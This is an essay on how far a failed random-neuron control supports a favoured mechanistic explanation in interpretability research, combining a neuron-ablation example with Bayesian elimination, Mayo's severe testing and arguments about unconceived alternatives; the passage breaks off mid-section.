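# How Much a Failed Shortcut Supports a Mechanistic Explanation

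## The inference from a failed shortcut to a favoured mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of a network compute what, and how they combine to produce a behaviour. Researchers usually defend such an explanation by disabling or altering the parts it names and checking that the behaviour changes as it should. They then do the same to randomly chosen parts, because damage to a network can change its output whether or not the explanation is right. When the random damage does little, they conclude that the simple explanation that any damage would change the behaviour has failed, and that their own has gained support. How much support it has gained depends on what other explanations there are, and the random damage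 tests only one of them.

A good example appeared in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons, the small computing units in a modern language model, have one main job that a person can understand. One of his demonstrations, which Yavuz (2026) describes in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses the language model Qwen3-32B and a riddle about the Pride Lands, the kingdom in the film *The Lion King*. The model answers "Scar". With 18 "Lion King" neurons removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. With 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead, the probability of "Scar" is still 0.91.

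People have begun to rely on explanations like this one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model. An auditor who is wrong about what the neurons do may watch the wrong ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

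### Parts of a network and ways to interfere with them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Most of what is added comes from two kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's, so the vector for "he" can include information from the name three lines earlier. An MLP works on each position separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in the MLPs.

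A neuron is a hidden unit inside an MLP. On each input it takes a single value, its activation. (The word also covers the output of larger components such as attention heads, which is a vector.) Shone and Dunlap describe the neuron as adding its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a neuron with activation 3 adds three times its vector.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that someone claims produces a behaviour. It can be made of attention heads, whole MLPs or single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. They also studied a question built much like the riddle, in which the model has to go from a city to its state and then to that state's capital, and found small sets of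 neurons that carry the separate steps.

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with something uninformative and measuring the change in behaviour. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over other text, and resampling sets it to its value on a different input. These can change the activation by very different amounts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the *Lion King* riddle, an average of 0.2 over ordinary text, and a value of 2.8 on a riddle about another film. Zero ablation changes its activation by 3.0, mean ablation by 2.8, and resampling from the other riddle by only 0.2. If the answer collapses under zero ablation but survives resampling, the model needed the neuron to be active, but there is no evidence that it needed information about *The Lion King* from it. Yavuz notes that Goodfire's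 public account does not specify which intervention removed the 18 neurons. In Yavuz's own experiments on smaller models, the choice of intervention could make a large effect vanish.

Activation patching is similar to resampling, except that the experimenter deliberately chooses the source of the new value. For example, the experimenter runs the model on the question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?", copies some activations from that run into a run on the full riddle, and checks whether the answer moves toward "Simba". Patching can therefore show what a component's activation carries, whereas zero ablation can only show what the model loses without it.

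Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), for instance, the vector separates English from Chinese. Adding it while a Qwen model was writing English raised the proportion of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994.

That number means little alone, since a hard enough push in any direction will affect a model. It has to be compared with a control, which is a run designed to reproduce the effect if a given simpler explanation is true. The control for the language direction was a random direction of equal length, which gave a proportion of 0.027. In the opposite experiment, from Chinese to English, the language direction cut the proportion of Chinese characters to 0.001, while the random direction left it at 0.866. Cammarata's 18 random neurons are the control for the riddle.

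### The argument in five lines

The favoured explanation, H, is the one a study sets out to support. For the riddle, H is the hypothesis that the 18 neurons carry the model's information about *The Lion King*, and that the model cannot produce "Scar" without it. A shortcut, S, is a simpler rival explanation of the same effect. Here S is generic disruption: removing any 18 neurons from those layers impairs the model enough to change its answer. The argument runs as follows.

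1. Removing the 18 "Lion King" neurons changes the answer from "Scar" to "Simba".
2. H predicts this effect.
3. S would predict it too, and would also predict that removing 18 random neurons from the same layers changes the answer.
4. Removing 18 random neurons does not change the answer, so S fails to reproduce the effect.
5. Therefore H is supported.

Lines 3 and 4 make a sound case against S, at least in the form given here, but the step from "S is wrong" to "H is right" in line 5 needs a further premise. The argument is an ordinary elimination if H and S are the only serious candidates, an assumption that studies of this kind seldom state. Without that assumption, H is still only one possible explanation among all those that nobody tried, including the catch-all (C), the hypothesis that neither H nor any rival considered so far is right.

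Line 2 gives H some support of its own, because H's prediction could have failed. But line 2 likewise supports any other explanation that predicts "Simba", and it is not hard to think of one for the riddle.

In most models, most neurons do very little on any given token, so a random 18 would probably include few strong ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. A random 18 from a model like that would include about 1.4 of the strong 7.8 percent on average (18 × 0.078), and nearly a quarter of such draws would include none. The share varies between models. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit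 on error to other models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5 percent of its neurons, which would put about four strong ones in a random 18. Even so, the random removal probably took away much less activity than removing the "Lion King" group did. The control therefore hardly tests a second shortcut, that removing any 18 neurons strongly active on this riddle would upset the answer.

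The answer "Simba" is some evidence against generic disruption, since a confused model could have given any answer, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The riddle takes two steps, and one has to identify Simba before one can get to Scar. When Yavuz gave questions of this form to three small models with nothing removed, they failed many of them, and their typical mistake was to stop halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. "Simba" may simply be the answer a model gives when something has weakened its ability to take the second step. The answer is also slightly awkward for H as stated above. If the 18 neurons held all of the model's information about the film, removing them should have lost Simba along with Scar. A defender of H can reasonably say that the neurons hold only part of that information, or that they carry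 the second step in particular, but these are different mechanistic explanations, and the random control cannot distinguish between them.

How much a successful control supports H depends on how much H claims. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroed each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and measured the damage to a task in which the model has to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. It then took the five heads that mattered most on one set of examples and tested them on held-out examples. Their average effect was larger than that of random heads and of random heads from the same layers, with p = 0.001 in each case, about the smallest value that the 1,000 random draws could give. So these heads matter for copying. To test whether they matter *especially* for copying, the paper checked whether their effect on copying exceeded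 their effect on an unrelated arithmetic task by more than it would for random heads. This gave p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a planned rerun. The ablations therefore gave good support to the claim that these heads contribute to copying, but very little to the claim that they are "copying heads", which is the one that sounds like a mechanism.

### What beats the control, and what the explanation leaves out

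Even a reader who accepts all five lines can misread the size of the result by confusing two different remainders. One is what remains after subtracting the control, and the other is what the favoured explanation cannot account for.

The positive residual is the part of a measured effect that remains after one subtracts the control's effect. (The name has nothing to do with the residual stream.) Let M be whatever the experimenter measures, here the probability of "Scar". The effect of removing some neurons is M in the untouched model minus M after the removal, so

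positive residual = (M untouched − M without the group) − (M untouched − M without the random neurons)

= M without the random neurons − M without the group.

The model's original confidence cancels out of the positive residual, which for the riddle is 0.91 − 0.24 = 0.67. The residual measures how far the "Lion King" group's result exceeds the random group's, and a large value is evidence against the shortcut that the random group represents.

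The unexplained remainder is the part of the model's behaviour that the favoured explanation fails to reproduce. Measuring it requires using the explanation to reproduce the behaviour. Tigges and colleagues did this for single neurons. AI agents wrote a short description of what a neuron responds to, and a second model used only that description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by ablating the neuron, leaving an unexplained remainder of 27 percent. For circuits, according to Barez and colleagues, explanations usually account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, which leaves a remainder of 20 to 40 percent.

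The positive residual and the unexplained remainder come from different experiments, so a large residual does not imply a small remainder. In an invented example, a model prefers the right answer to the wrong one by 5 points. Removing the proposed circuit reduces this lead to 1, while removing a random set of components of the same size reduces it to 4.5. The positive residual is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. In a second experiment, the circuit is kept, everything outside it is replaced with uninformative values, and the lead is 3. The unexplained remainder is 5 − 3 = 2, or 40 percent of the behaviour. The residual and the remainder add up to 5.5, which is more than the original lead, so they are not parts of the same total. A stricter control could shrink the residual to 1 without changing the remainder.

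Especially with facts, a small group of neurons can have a large effect and still be a small part of the mechanism. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, since several paths lead to the same fact. The 0.24 probability that "Scar" keeps after the removal may come from such paths, but it does not measure how much of the mechanism is left unexplained. Measuring that would require keeping the 18 neurons, replacing the rest of the circuit's surroundings, and seeing how often the model still answers "Scar". Both probabilities that Yavuz quotes come from removing neurons, so a positive residual of 0.67 is compatible with an explanation that covers nearly all of the model's route to "Scar" or very little of it.

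## How far the failure of one rival raises the probability of another

When an explanation fails, the surviving explanations share its probability in proportion to what each already had. In the riddle about the Pride Lands, H, the favoured explanation, therefore gains only part of that probability. The catch-all (C) gains part of it too, even though nobody has argued for C.

In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff models elimination by assigning a probability to each available hypothesis and to the catch-all. Evidence against one hypothesis raises the probabilities of the others. The model is Bayesian, meaning it treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by Bayes's theorem. Ruhmkorff writes about the fundamental theories of science, but the same arithmetic applies to hypotheses about neurons.

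### The elimination formula

Suppose that exactly one of H, S (the shortcut) and C is true, so that their probabilities add up to 1. These are the probabilities a researcher gives them after seeing the main effect but before running the control. Let F stand for the control's failure to reproduce the effect, and P(F | H) for the probability of F if H is true. Bayes's theorem gives

P(H | F) = P(H) P(F | H) / [P(H) P(F | H) + P(S) P(F | S) + P(C) P(F | C)].

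If S is incompatible with the failure, P(F | S) is 0 and the middle term disappears. If the failure is equally probable under H and C, then P(F | H) and P(F | C) are the same number, k, which cancels:

P(H | F) = k P(H) / [k P(H) + k P(C)] = P(H) / [P(H) + P(C)].

The same steps give P(C | F) = P(C) / [P(H) + P(C)]. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of H against C after the failure:

P(H | F) / P(C | F) = P(H) / P(C).

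If H, S and C start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the failure of S raises H to 0.6 and C to 0.4. Both have doubled, so the odds between them are still 3 to 2, as they were before the experiment. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance* states the general rule that if two models predict some data equally well, the data cannot discriminate between them.

Eliminating more shortcuts does not solve this problem. If a study eliminates all five of the shortcuts it starts with, H still ends at P(H) / [P(H) + P(C)], where P(H) and P(C) are the original values. If C starts out as probable as H, the formula becomes P(H) / [2 P(H)], so H cannot rise above 1/2. Ruhmkorff derives this limit from the philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument that, given the history of science, there is probably at least one unconceived theory as plausible as the best one available. Ruhmkorff doubts that the history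 supports that conclusion, and it is hard to say whether anyone can assign a probability to C. But the limit applies for anyone who thinks C starts out as probable as H, however many controls of this kind they run.

### Controls that can mislead

Real controls are less decisive. The random neurons might happen to include an important one, so that removing them changes the answer even though S is false. Or S might be true and the random removal happen to be unusually mild. Suppose that the shortcut reproduces the effect with probability 0.95 if S is true and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of failure is then 0.05 under S and 0.9 under H or C. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of failure gives

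H: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

S: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

C: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The three products add up to 0.475, the prior probability that the shortcut fails. Dividing each product by this total gives probabilities of 0.57 for H, 0.05 for S and 0.38 for C. If the shortcut succeeds instead, the products are 0.03, 0.475 and 0.02, and the probability of H drops to 0.06.

Now suppose S was never very plausible. H still starts at 0.3, but S starts at only 0.1 and C at 0.6. The control is as accurate as before.

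| | Plausible rival | Implausible rival |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities of H, S, C | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| Probability that the shortcut fails | 0.475 | 0.815 |
| H after the shortcut fails | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| H after the shortcut succeeds | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| H after a failure that refutes S outright | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The failure of S, the implausible rival, raises the probability of H by only three percentage points, because S had little probability to begin with and two thirds of what it lost went to C. Even a control that refuted S with certainty would leave H at 0.33, so there is little point in repeating the control with a thousand more random sets.

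The riddle is probably closer to the right-hand column, since 18 random neurons would include few strongly active ones, and removing them was never very likely to change the answer. Removing 18 *strongly active* neurons instead would test a more plausible shortcut, and the result could raise or lower the probability of H much more.

A researcher can work out in advance how much is at stake in each direction. Let R be the result that the shortcut does reproduce the effect. The probability of H before the experiment has to equal the average of its two possible later values, weighted by how probable each result is:

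P(H) = P(F) P(H | F) + P(R) P(H | R).

Rearranging gives

P(F) × (rise in H after failure) = P(R) × (fall in H after success).

The less expected result therefore always changes the probability of H by more percentage points. With the implausible rival, failure has probability 0.815 and raises the probability of H by about 3 points, while success has probability 0.185 and lowers it by about 14. With the plausible rival, the two results are almost equally likely, and failure raises the probability of H by 27 points while success lowers it by 24. If everyone expects a control to fail, its failure adds little support for H, and the experiment is informative mainly if the shortcut unexpectedly succeeds, as has happened in some interpretability studies.

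### Strong evidence against the wrong rival

Such results are often reported as a Bayes factor, which hides the difference between the two columns. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. For H against S it is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 in both columns. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a conventional scale on which a factor between 10 and 30 is "strong evidence". A paper could therefore report strong evidence for H over S in either column, and a reader could easily miss that H ends up with a probability of 0.57 in one and 0.33 in the other.

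Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, uses the name "fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism" for taking data as good evidence for H because one of several alternatives does much worse. In an example she takes from van Dongen and colleagues, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the Bayes factor for "90 percent of swans are white" over "all swans are black" is infinite. But one white swan is hardly a test of the 90 percent hypothesis, since it also fits 30 percent or 60 percent.

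*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2016) gives a more realistic example. A food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20 percent chance if it is careless. All five tests come back positive. Each positive result is 20 times as probable in a careless kitchen, so the Bayes factor for carelessness is 20⁵, or 3.2 million. But even in a careless kitchen, all five dishes would be infected only about once in 3,125 visits. The inspector reasonably begins to suspect that something has contaminated her test strips, because carelessness explains the results poorly even though they strongly favor it over the only alternative she had considered.

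Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, distinguishes how well a hypothesis does against the alternatives people have thought of from how close it is to the truth. Doing well against those alternatives gives grounds for thinking the hypothesis is close to the truth only if there are also grounds for thinking that no serious alternative is missing.

### Evidence that separates H from the catch-all

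To raise the probability of H relative to C, a researcher needs a result that is more probable under H than under C. A positive residual alone usually doesn't qualify, because it is as probable under C as under H. Its sign, size, or pattern across inputs can qualify.

For the riddle, suppose H is the narrower claim that the 18 neurons carry the second step, from Simba to Scar. Then removing them should spoil questions about Simba's relatives but leave the model able to say who the main character of *The Lion King* is. Suppose this pattern has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.16 if S or C is true, whatever the control did. The Bayes factor is 5 for H over both. If the experimenter finds the pattern after the shortcut has failed, the products for the plausible rival become

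H: 0.27 × 5 = 1.35

S: 0.025

C: 0.18

and H reaches 1.35 / 1.555, or about 0.87. The odds of H against C have gone from 1.5 to 7.5, entirely because of the pattern.

With the implausible rival, the same pattern raises the probability of H from 0.33 to 0.71. Finding the pattern without running the control would raise it from 0.3 to 0.68 in either case, since the pattern counts equally against S and C. So the control adds 19 points when the rival is plausible and 3 when it is implausible. A researcher who has time for only one of the two experiments and doesn't find the shortcut very plausible should look for the pattern.

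Large Bayes factors tend to come from specific predictions. Van Dongen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, the fourth and the seventh. In a month of 30 days there are 4,060 ways to have three rainy days. If these are all equally likely under the vaguer theory, rain on exactly those days favours the specific theory by a factor of 4,060.

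Their worked example is less extreme and compares two invented hypotheses about the success rates of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. The vague one puts one rate below 50 percent and the other above it, while the specific one puts them at 20 to 30 percent and 70 to 80 percent. The data fit both hypotheses perfectly. With 20 patients per treatment, the Bayes factor over a model that allows any rates is 16.53 for the specific hypothesis and 3.89 for the vague one. With only four patients per treatment, the specific hypothesis still gets 4.37, more than the vague one gets with 20. The specific hypothesis also loses support much faster when the data miss its range. "These neurons matter for questions about *The Lion King*" is a vague hypothesis, so even data that fit it well can give it only limited support.

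Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory of gravity could not explain, so astronomers proposed that an unseen planet closer to the Sun was the cause. Observations ruled that planet out, but its absence alone would have supported any other explanation of the shift. According to Costa (2025) in *Evidence and Elimination*, general relativity won because it gave the observed shift a high probability with no adjustable parameters.

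Adjustable explanations get less credit. In the Bayesian calculation, the probability of the data under a hypothesis is an average over all the versions of the hypothesis that were open beforehand, weighted by how plausible each was. Suppose H had five equally plausible versions, and only one of them allowed the pattern that turned up. The probability of the pattern under H is then 0.8 / 5 = 0.16, the same as under C, and the Bayes factor falls from 5 to 1. In the riddle, for example, the claim about the second step may well be true, but the answer "Simba" suggested it, and so gives it much less support than a successful prediction would have. (The 0.16 for C is itself a guess, since an explanation that nobody has formulated makes no definite predictions.)

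### When both explanations are partly true

The calculations so far assume that only one of H, S and C is true, which is often unrealistic. Removing the "Lion King" neurons could take away information about the film and also disrupt the model generally, and the answer might change because of both. If the control fails to reproduce the whole effect, that failure refutes only "S alone", the claim that disruption explains the whole effect.

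Ruhmkorff describes a scientific debate about the origin of modern humans. One side held that they evolved in Africa and migrated to the rest of the world, and the other that they evolved independently in several regions. As genetic data accumulated, the two positions gave way to a range of theories in which different archaic populations contributed to different degrees.

In the example with the plausible rival, we can split the 0.3 for H into 0.15 for "H alone" and 0.15 for "both". If the failure has a probability of 0.9 under each, each rises to 0.28. The earlier 0.57 is their sum, so it is the probability of the weak claim that H is at least part of the explanation.

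The result can count against "H alone". For example, removing random neurons might reproduce 40 percent of the effect. "H alone" predicts almost no effect from random neurons, so this result might have a probability of 0.1 under "H alone", 0.6 under "both", 0.05 under "S alone" and 0.3 under C. The probability of "both" then rises from 0.15 to 0.47, and that of "H alone" falls from 0.15 to 0.08. A paper that recorded only that the control failed to reproduce the effect would count this as a success for H.

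A better approach is to test a hypothesis about how much of the effect a factor is responsible for. *Error Statistics and Learning From Error* (Mayo, 1997) includes, among its examples of testable claims, the claim that a factor is responsible for at least a certain percentage of an effect. The denial, that the factor is responsible for a smaller percentage, is equally definite. An interpretability researcher could likewise test whether the loss of film information accounts for at least 60 percent of the drop in the probability of "Scar".

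Subtracting the control's effect measures the share due to lost information only under two conditions. The random removal must disrupt the model as much as the targeted removal does, which is doubtful for the riddle, and the effects of disruption and lost information must be additive. Suppose that disruption alone lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 1 point, losing the information alone lowers it by 1, and both together lower it by 4, because the model can compensate for either problem but not for both. Subtracting the control's effect then leaves 4 − 1 = 3 points, three times the effect of losing the information alone.

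### Popper's asymmetry

Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for his account of falsification, would have objected to giving H a probability at all. He started from a logical asymmetry. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, nobody can conclusively verify a universal statement such as "all swans are white", but a single black swan would refute it. One unicorn would verify an existential statement such as "unicorns exist", but failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

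In its strict form, generic disruption is the universal claim that removing *any* 18 neurons from those layers changes the answer. A single random set whose removal leaves the answer as "Scar" refutes it. C is the existential claim that some other mechanism produces the results, and no list of failed shortcuts can refute that. This is a large part of why S is so much easier to rule out than C in studies of this kind.

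Popper did not think that H becomes probable when S fails. He called a hypothesis "corroborated" when it survives a serious attempt to refute it, and the test with random neurons was an attempt to refute S. He would advise running an experiment that H could fail. Bayesians often give the same advice for a different reason, which is that a specific prediction that could easily have failed can produce a large Bayes factor.

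Costa argues that the two views are closer than they look. He points out that Popper, in his later work, thought it made sense to reject a theory only when there was a better rival. Costa recasts falsification as a comparison in which a theory is rejected because it gives the data a vanishingly small probability compared with an alternative. This suits ablation experiments, whose results are statistical and rarely contradict a hypothesis outright. *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference* also combines the two views, keeping strict elimination for framing which hypotheses to test and treating the evidence probabilistically. But Costa's comparison needs models that assign definite probabilities to the data. S does this and C doesn't, so his version doesn't solve the problem of the catch-all.

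### Mayo's severe tests

Deborah Mayo has developed Popper's idea of a severe test into a theory of statistical evidence. On her account, data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would probably have done worse on the test if it were false. The severity of the test is the probability of that worse result.

For the imperfect control above, the claim "S is false" passes with severity 0.95, because the shortcut would have reproduced the effect with that probability if S were true. The claim "H is true" passes with severity of only 0.1, if one takes the least favourable way for H to be false, as Mayo does in her numerical examples. Here that is C being true, in which case the shortcut would have succeeded with probability 0.1. Both figures are the same for the plausible and the implausible rival, since severity does not depend on starting probabilities.

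Medical screening has the same structure. Mayo's 1997 paper discusses a breast cancer test that almost always gives an abnormal result when a woman has cancer, and does so 1 percent of the time when she has no breast disease. An abnormal result is good evidence against "no disease" but poor evidence for cancer, because various benign conditions may often produce it too. "No disease" corresponds to S, cancer to H, and the benign conditions to explanations within C.

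Mayo and the Bayesian agree that the failure of a shortcut is not, by itself, much of a test of H, but they differ on what to report. Mayo would have the researcher report that the effect is not generic disruption, and claim nothing further until another test warrants it. She compares this to testing a sore throat for strep, which a doctor can do without assigning probabilities to everything else it might be. The Bayesian wants a probability for H, but has to guess at C to get it. Someone who plans to rely on the neurons to monitor a model also needs that probability.

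Mayo and the Bayesian would also disagree about how much an implausible shortcut matters. For Mayo, the researcher has ruled out a specific error just as well whether or not anyone believed in it. For the Bayesian, the experiment has barely raised the probability of H, and testing a more plausible rival would have been a better use of time. If the aim is to decide whether H is true, the Bayesian's advice is better, because a long list of severely refuted shortcuts can look impressive even if nobody believed any of them.

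Mayo's account handles searches better. Suppose a researcher tries 20 groups of neurons, none of which has any special role, and reports any group that beats its control at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Mayo objects that a Bayes factor for the winning group does not account for the search, because it depends only on the probability of the observed data under the two hypotheses. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this about Bayes factors, but account for severity through the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. A Bayesian can also give a group found by searching a low starting probability. Mayo replies that this does not address the problem that the procedure had little chance of exposing a mistake. Interpretability researchers usually find their neurons and attention heads by searching,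 so on either view they should report how many candidates they tried. It also helps to test the winners on new examples, as the study of copying heads in GPT-2 did.

The share of true hypotheses among the candidates also matters. In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier (2025) describes a disease test that is wrong 5 percent of the time, both for people with the disease and for people without it. If one person in a thousand has the disease, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a probability of only about 0.019 of having it. A neuron group that passed an equally accurate test would have the same probability of being real if it came at random from a pool in which one candidate in a thousand was real. The philosopher Colin Howson used a case like this to argue that Mayo's approach is unsound. Dethier sides with Mayo on that charge because she accepts starting probabilities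 where known frequencies support them, but he finds her positive arguments no more decisive than her opponents'.

Severity may not escape the catch-all either. Calculating the severity of a test of H requires knowing how probable the result would be if H were false, and *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects that for many hypotheses "H is false" covers an indefinite number of alternatives, much as C does. *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (2013) argues that this sort of approach cannot severely test high-level theories. Mayo responds by breaking a large claim into local ones whose denials are definite. Mechanistic explanations can be divided this way fairly well, since they specify particular parts and what each one computes. But even if each part passed its test, a separate test would be needed to show that the parts combine as proposed.

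The two sides describe the same experiment differently. During the solar eclipse of 1919, Arthur Eddington measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Van Dongen and colleagues treat this as a contest between Newton and Einstein, whose theories made sharply different predictions. In Mayo's account, the astronomers first had to show that the deflection was larger than the 0.87 arcseconds Newton's theory allowed, and then that the Sun's gravity caused it. This meant testing and separately refuting many explanations that would have saved Newton's theory, some of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. The random neurons in the riddle correspond to the first step.

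## Explanations nobody has considered

In 1919, astronomers could test the explanations that would have saved Newton's theory because somebody had proposed them. Nobody can test the catch-all (C) this way, but how much the failure of S supports H depends on how probable C is. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about whether anyone can have evidence about that probability.

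### The best of a bad lot

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist and philosopher Duhem compared elimination in physics with proof by contradiction in geometry. A geometer can prove a theorem by showing that its denial leads to an absurdity, because there is no third possibility. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to settle the nature of light in the same way. Newton had held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and Huygens that it consists of waves in a medium. The projectile theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, which seemed to prove the wave theory. But James Clerk Maxwell showed that light might instead be an electrical disturbance. Duhem concluded that physicists can never be sure they have listed every possible hypothesis.

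Duhem also doubted that Foucault had refuted the projectile hypothesis itself. The prediction about water depended on further assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles, and a defender could have changed those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a case where this kind of defence worked. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed there was an eighth planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846, but the same defence failed for Mercury's orbit. Someone could defend generic disruption in the same way, by blaming the inactivity of the 18 random neurons in the riddle.

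The philosopher van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, made a similar objection to inference to the best explanation, the rule that one should believe whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. People can only compare the hypotheses they have, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Anyone who thinks the winner is probably true must already think that the truth is probably among the hypotheses compared.

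One reply Van Fraassen considers is that humans have a natural talent for finding the right hypotheses. He answers that evolution selects for what worked in the past, which doesn't guarantee success with new theories. Another reply is that scientists have to choose something. He compares this to a princess who must open one of several doors, with tigers behind all but one. Her choice shows at most that she thought her door was no worse than the others. An auditor with a deadline may also have to rely on the "Lion King" neuron explanation, but the deadline doesn't make it more probable.

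Van Fraassen also makes a more ambitious argument, though only the modest objection is worth keeping. Many theories, most of which nobody has formulated, would explain the evidence as well as our best one does, and most of them must be false. If we know nothing else that bears on whether ours is true, we should treat it as a random member of that group, and therefore as probably false. He admits that he thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, and he uses it only against people who accept inference to the best explanation as a rule.

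Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, replies that the objection defeats only careless versions of the rule. In his version, people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. This seems right, but a researcher who has tested a single shortcut is not at that stage and still needs a way to get there.

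### What the history of science shows

Van Fraassen relies only on the possibility that a better explanation has been overlooked. Kyle Stanford tries to show from history that one usually has been. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus 2009) sets out the historical part of Stanford's argument as an induction. With Stanford's premise about elimination added, the argument is as follows.

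1. Elimination is reliable only if scientists have considered all the serious alternatives before they eliminate all but one.
2. Past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to the theories they favoured.
3. Present scientists probably fail in the same way.
4. Therefore we should not believe our best theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's main evidence for the second line, which comes from nineteenth-century biology. Darwin thought that parents' features directly cause the similar features of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might cause both. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on others. August Weismann did not think of a process that would leave a full copy of the hereditary information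 in every specialised cell. Stanford counts these as serious alternatives because later scientists accepted them, so his argument does not depend on evil demons or other far-fetched possibilities.

The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith object that these are failures of individuals. Other scientists found the missing theories within a few decades, and a larger scientific community with more time may do better. Stanford replies that the space of serious theories may be so large and ill-defined that no finite search would exhaust it.

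Ruhmkorff objects that history doesn't support that answer. He grants that scientists are bad at noticing rivals, but this doesn't show that there are rivals to notice now. He also argues that Stanford's sample is biased. The theories in it are successive attempts to explain the same phenomena, so current science is bound to count all but the latest as false. If there were only a handful of plausible theories of heredity, and scientists had found them one at a time, the historical record would look the same, but the current theory would probably be true.

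A list of explanations of neural networks that researchers later abandoned would have the same bias. It would be good evidence that researchers miss rival explanations. We would also have to count the explanations that held up to learn how often there is a rival to miss.

Magnus argues that a missed rival undermines a theory only if the evidence available at the time supported the rival equally well. Special relativity was compatible with everything physicists had observed by 1785, but they would have had no reason to take it seriously if someone had proposed it. Magnus still thinks Stanford has found a real problem, partly because scientists usually work within a shared framework and would get little done if they stopped to survey every alternative. But he thinks the problem has to be judged case by case, because sometimes all the alternatives can be ruled out. If a murder takes place in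 a secluded manor with only five possible suspects, clearing four of them shows that the fifth did it.

Interpretability researchers rarely have a complete list of possible explanations. The exception is very small networks, where they can check every possible circuit and usually find that many reproduce the behaviour. Nobody knows how many explanations would fit the behaviour of a large model.

So the history does not show that C is probable, and Ruhmkorff agrees that it does not show C to be improbable either. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, he suggests that the evidence may come only after generations of stable theories and vigorous attempts to replace them. Until then, he tentatively allows scientists to be as optimistic or pessimistic about C as they like, within limits, partly because some people do better science when they believe their theories. Even if true,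 that doesn't help someone decide whether to monitor a model with 18 neurons. It is more useful for them to see how much the starting probability of C affects the result. If H starts at 0.3, refuting S raises it to 0.75 if C started at 0.1, but only to 0.33 if C started at 0.6.

### When someone thinks of a new explanation

Sometimes a researcher thinks of another explanation and has to take its probability from the other hypotheses. Suppose the control has failed and left H at 0.57, S at 0.05 and C at 0.38, as in the earlier example with a plausible rival. Someone then proposes N, the hypothesis that the 18 neurons help the model take the second step of *any* two-step question, whatever the film.

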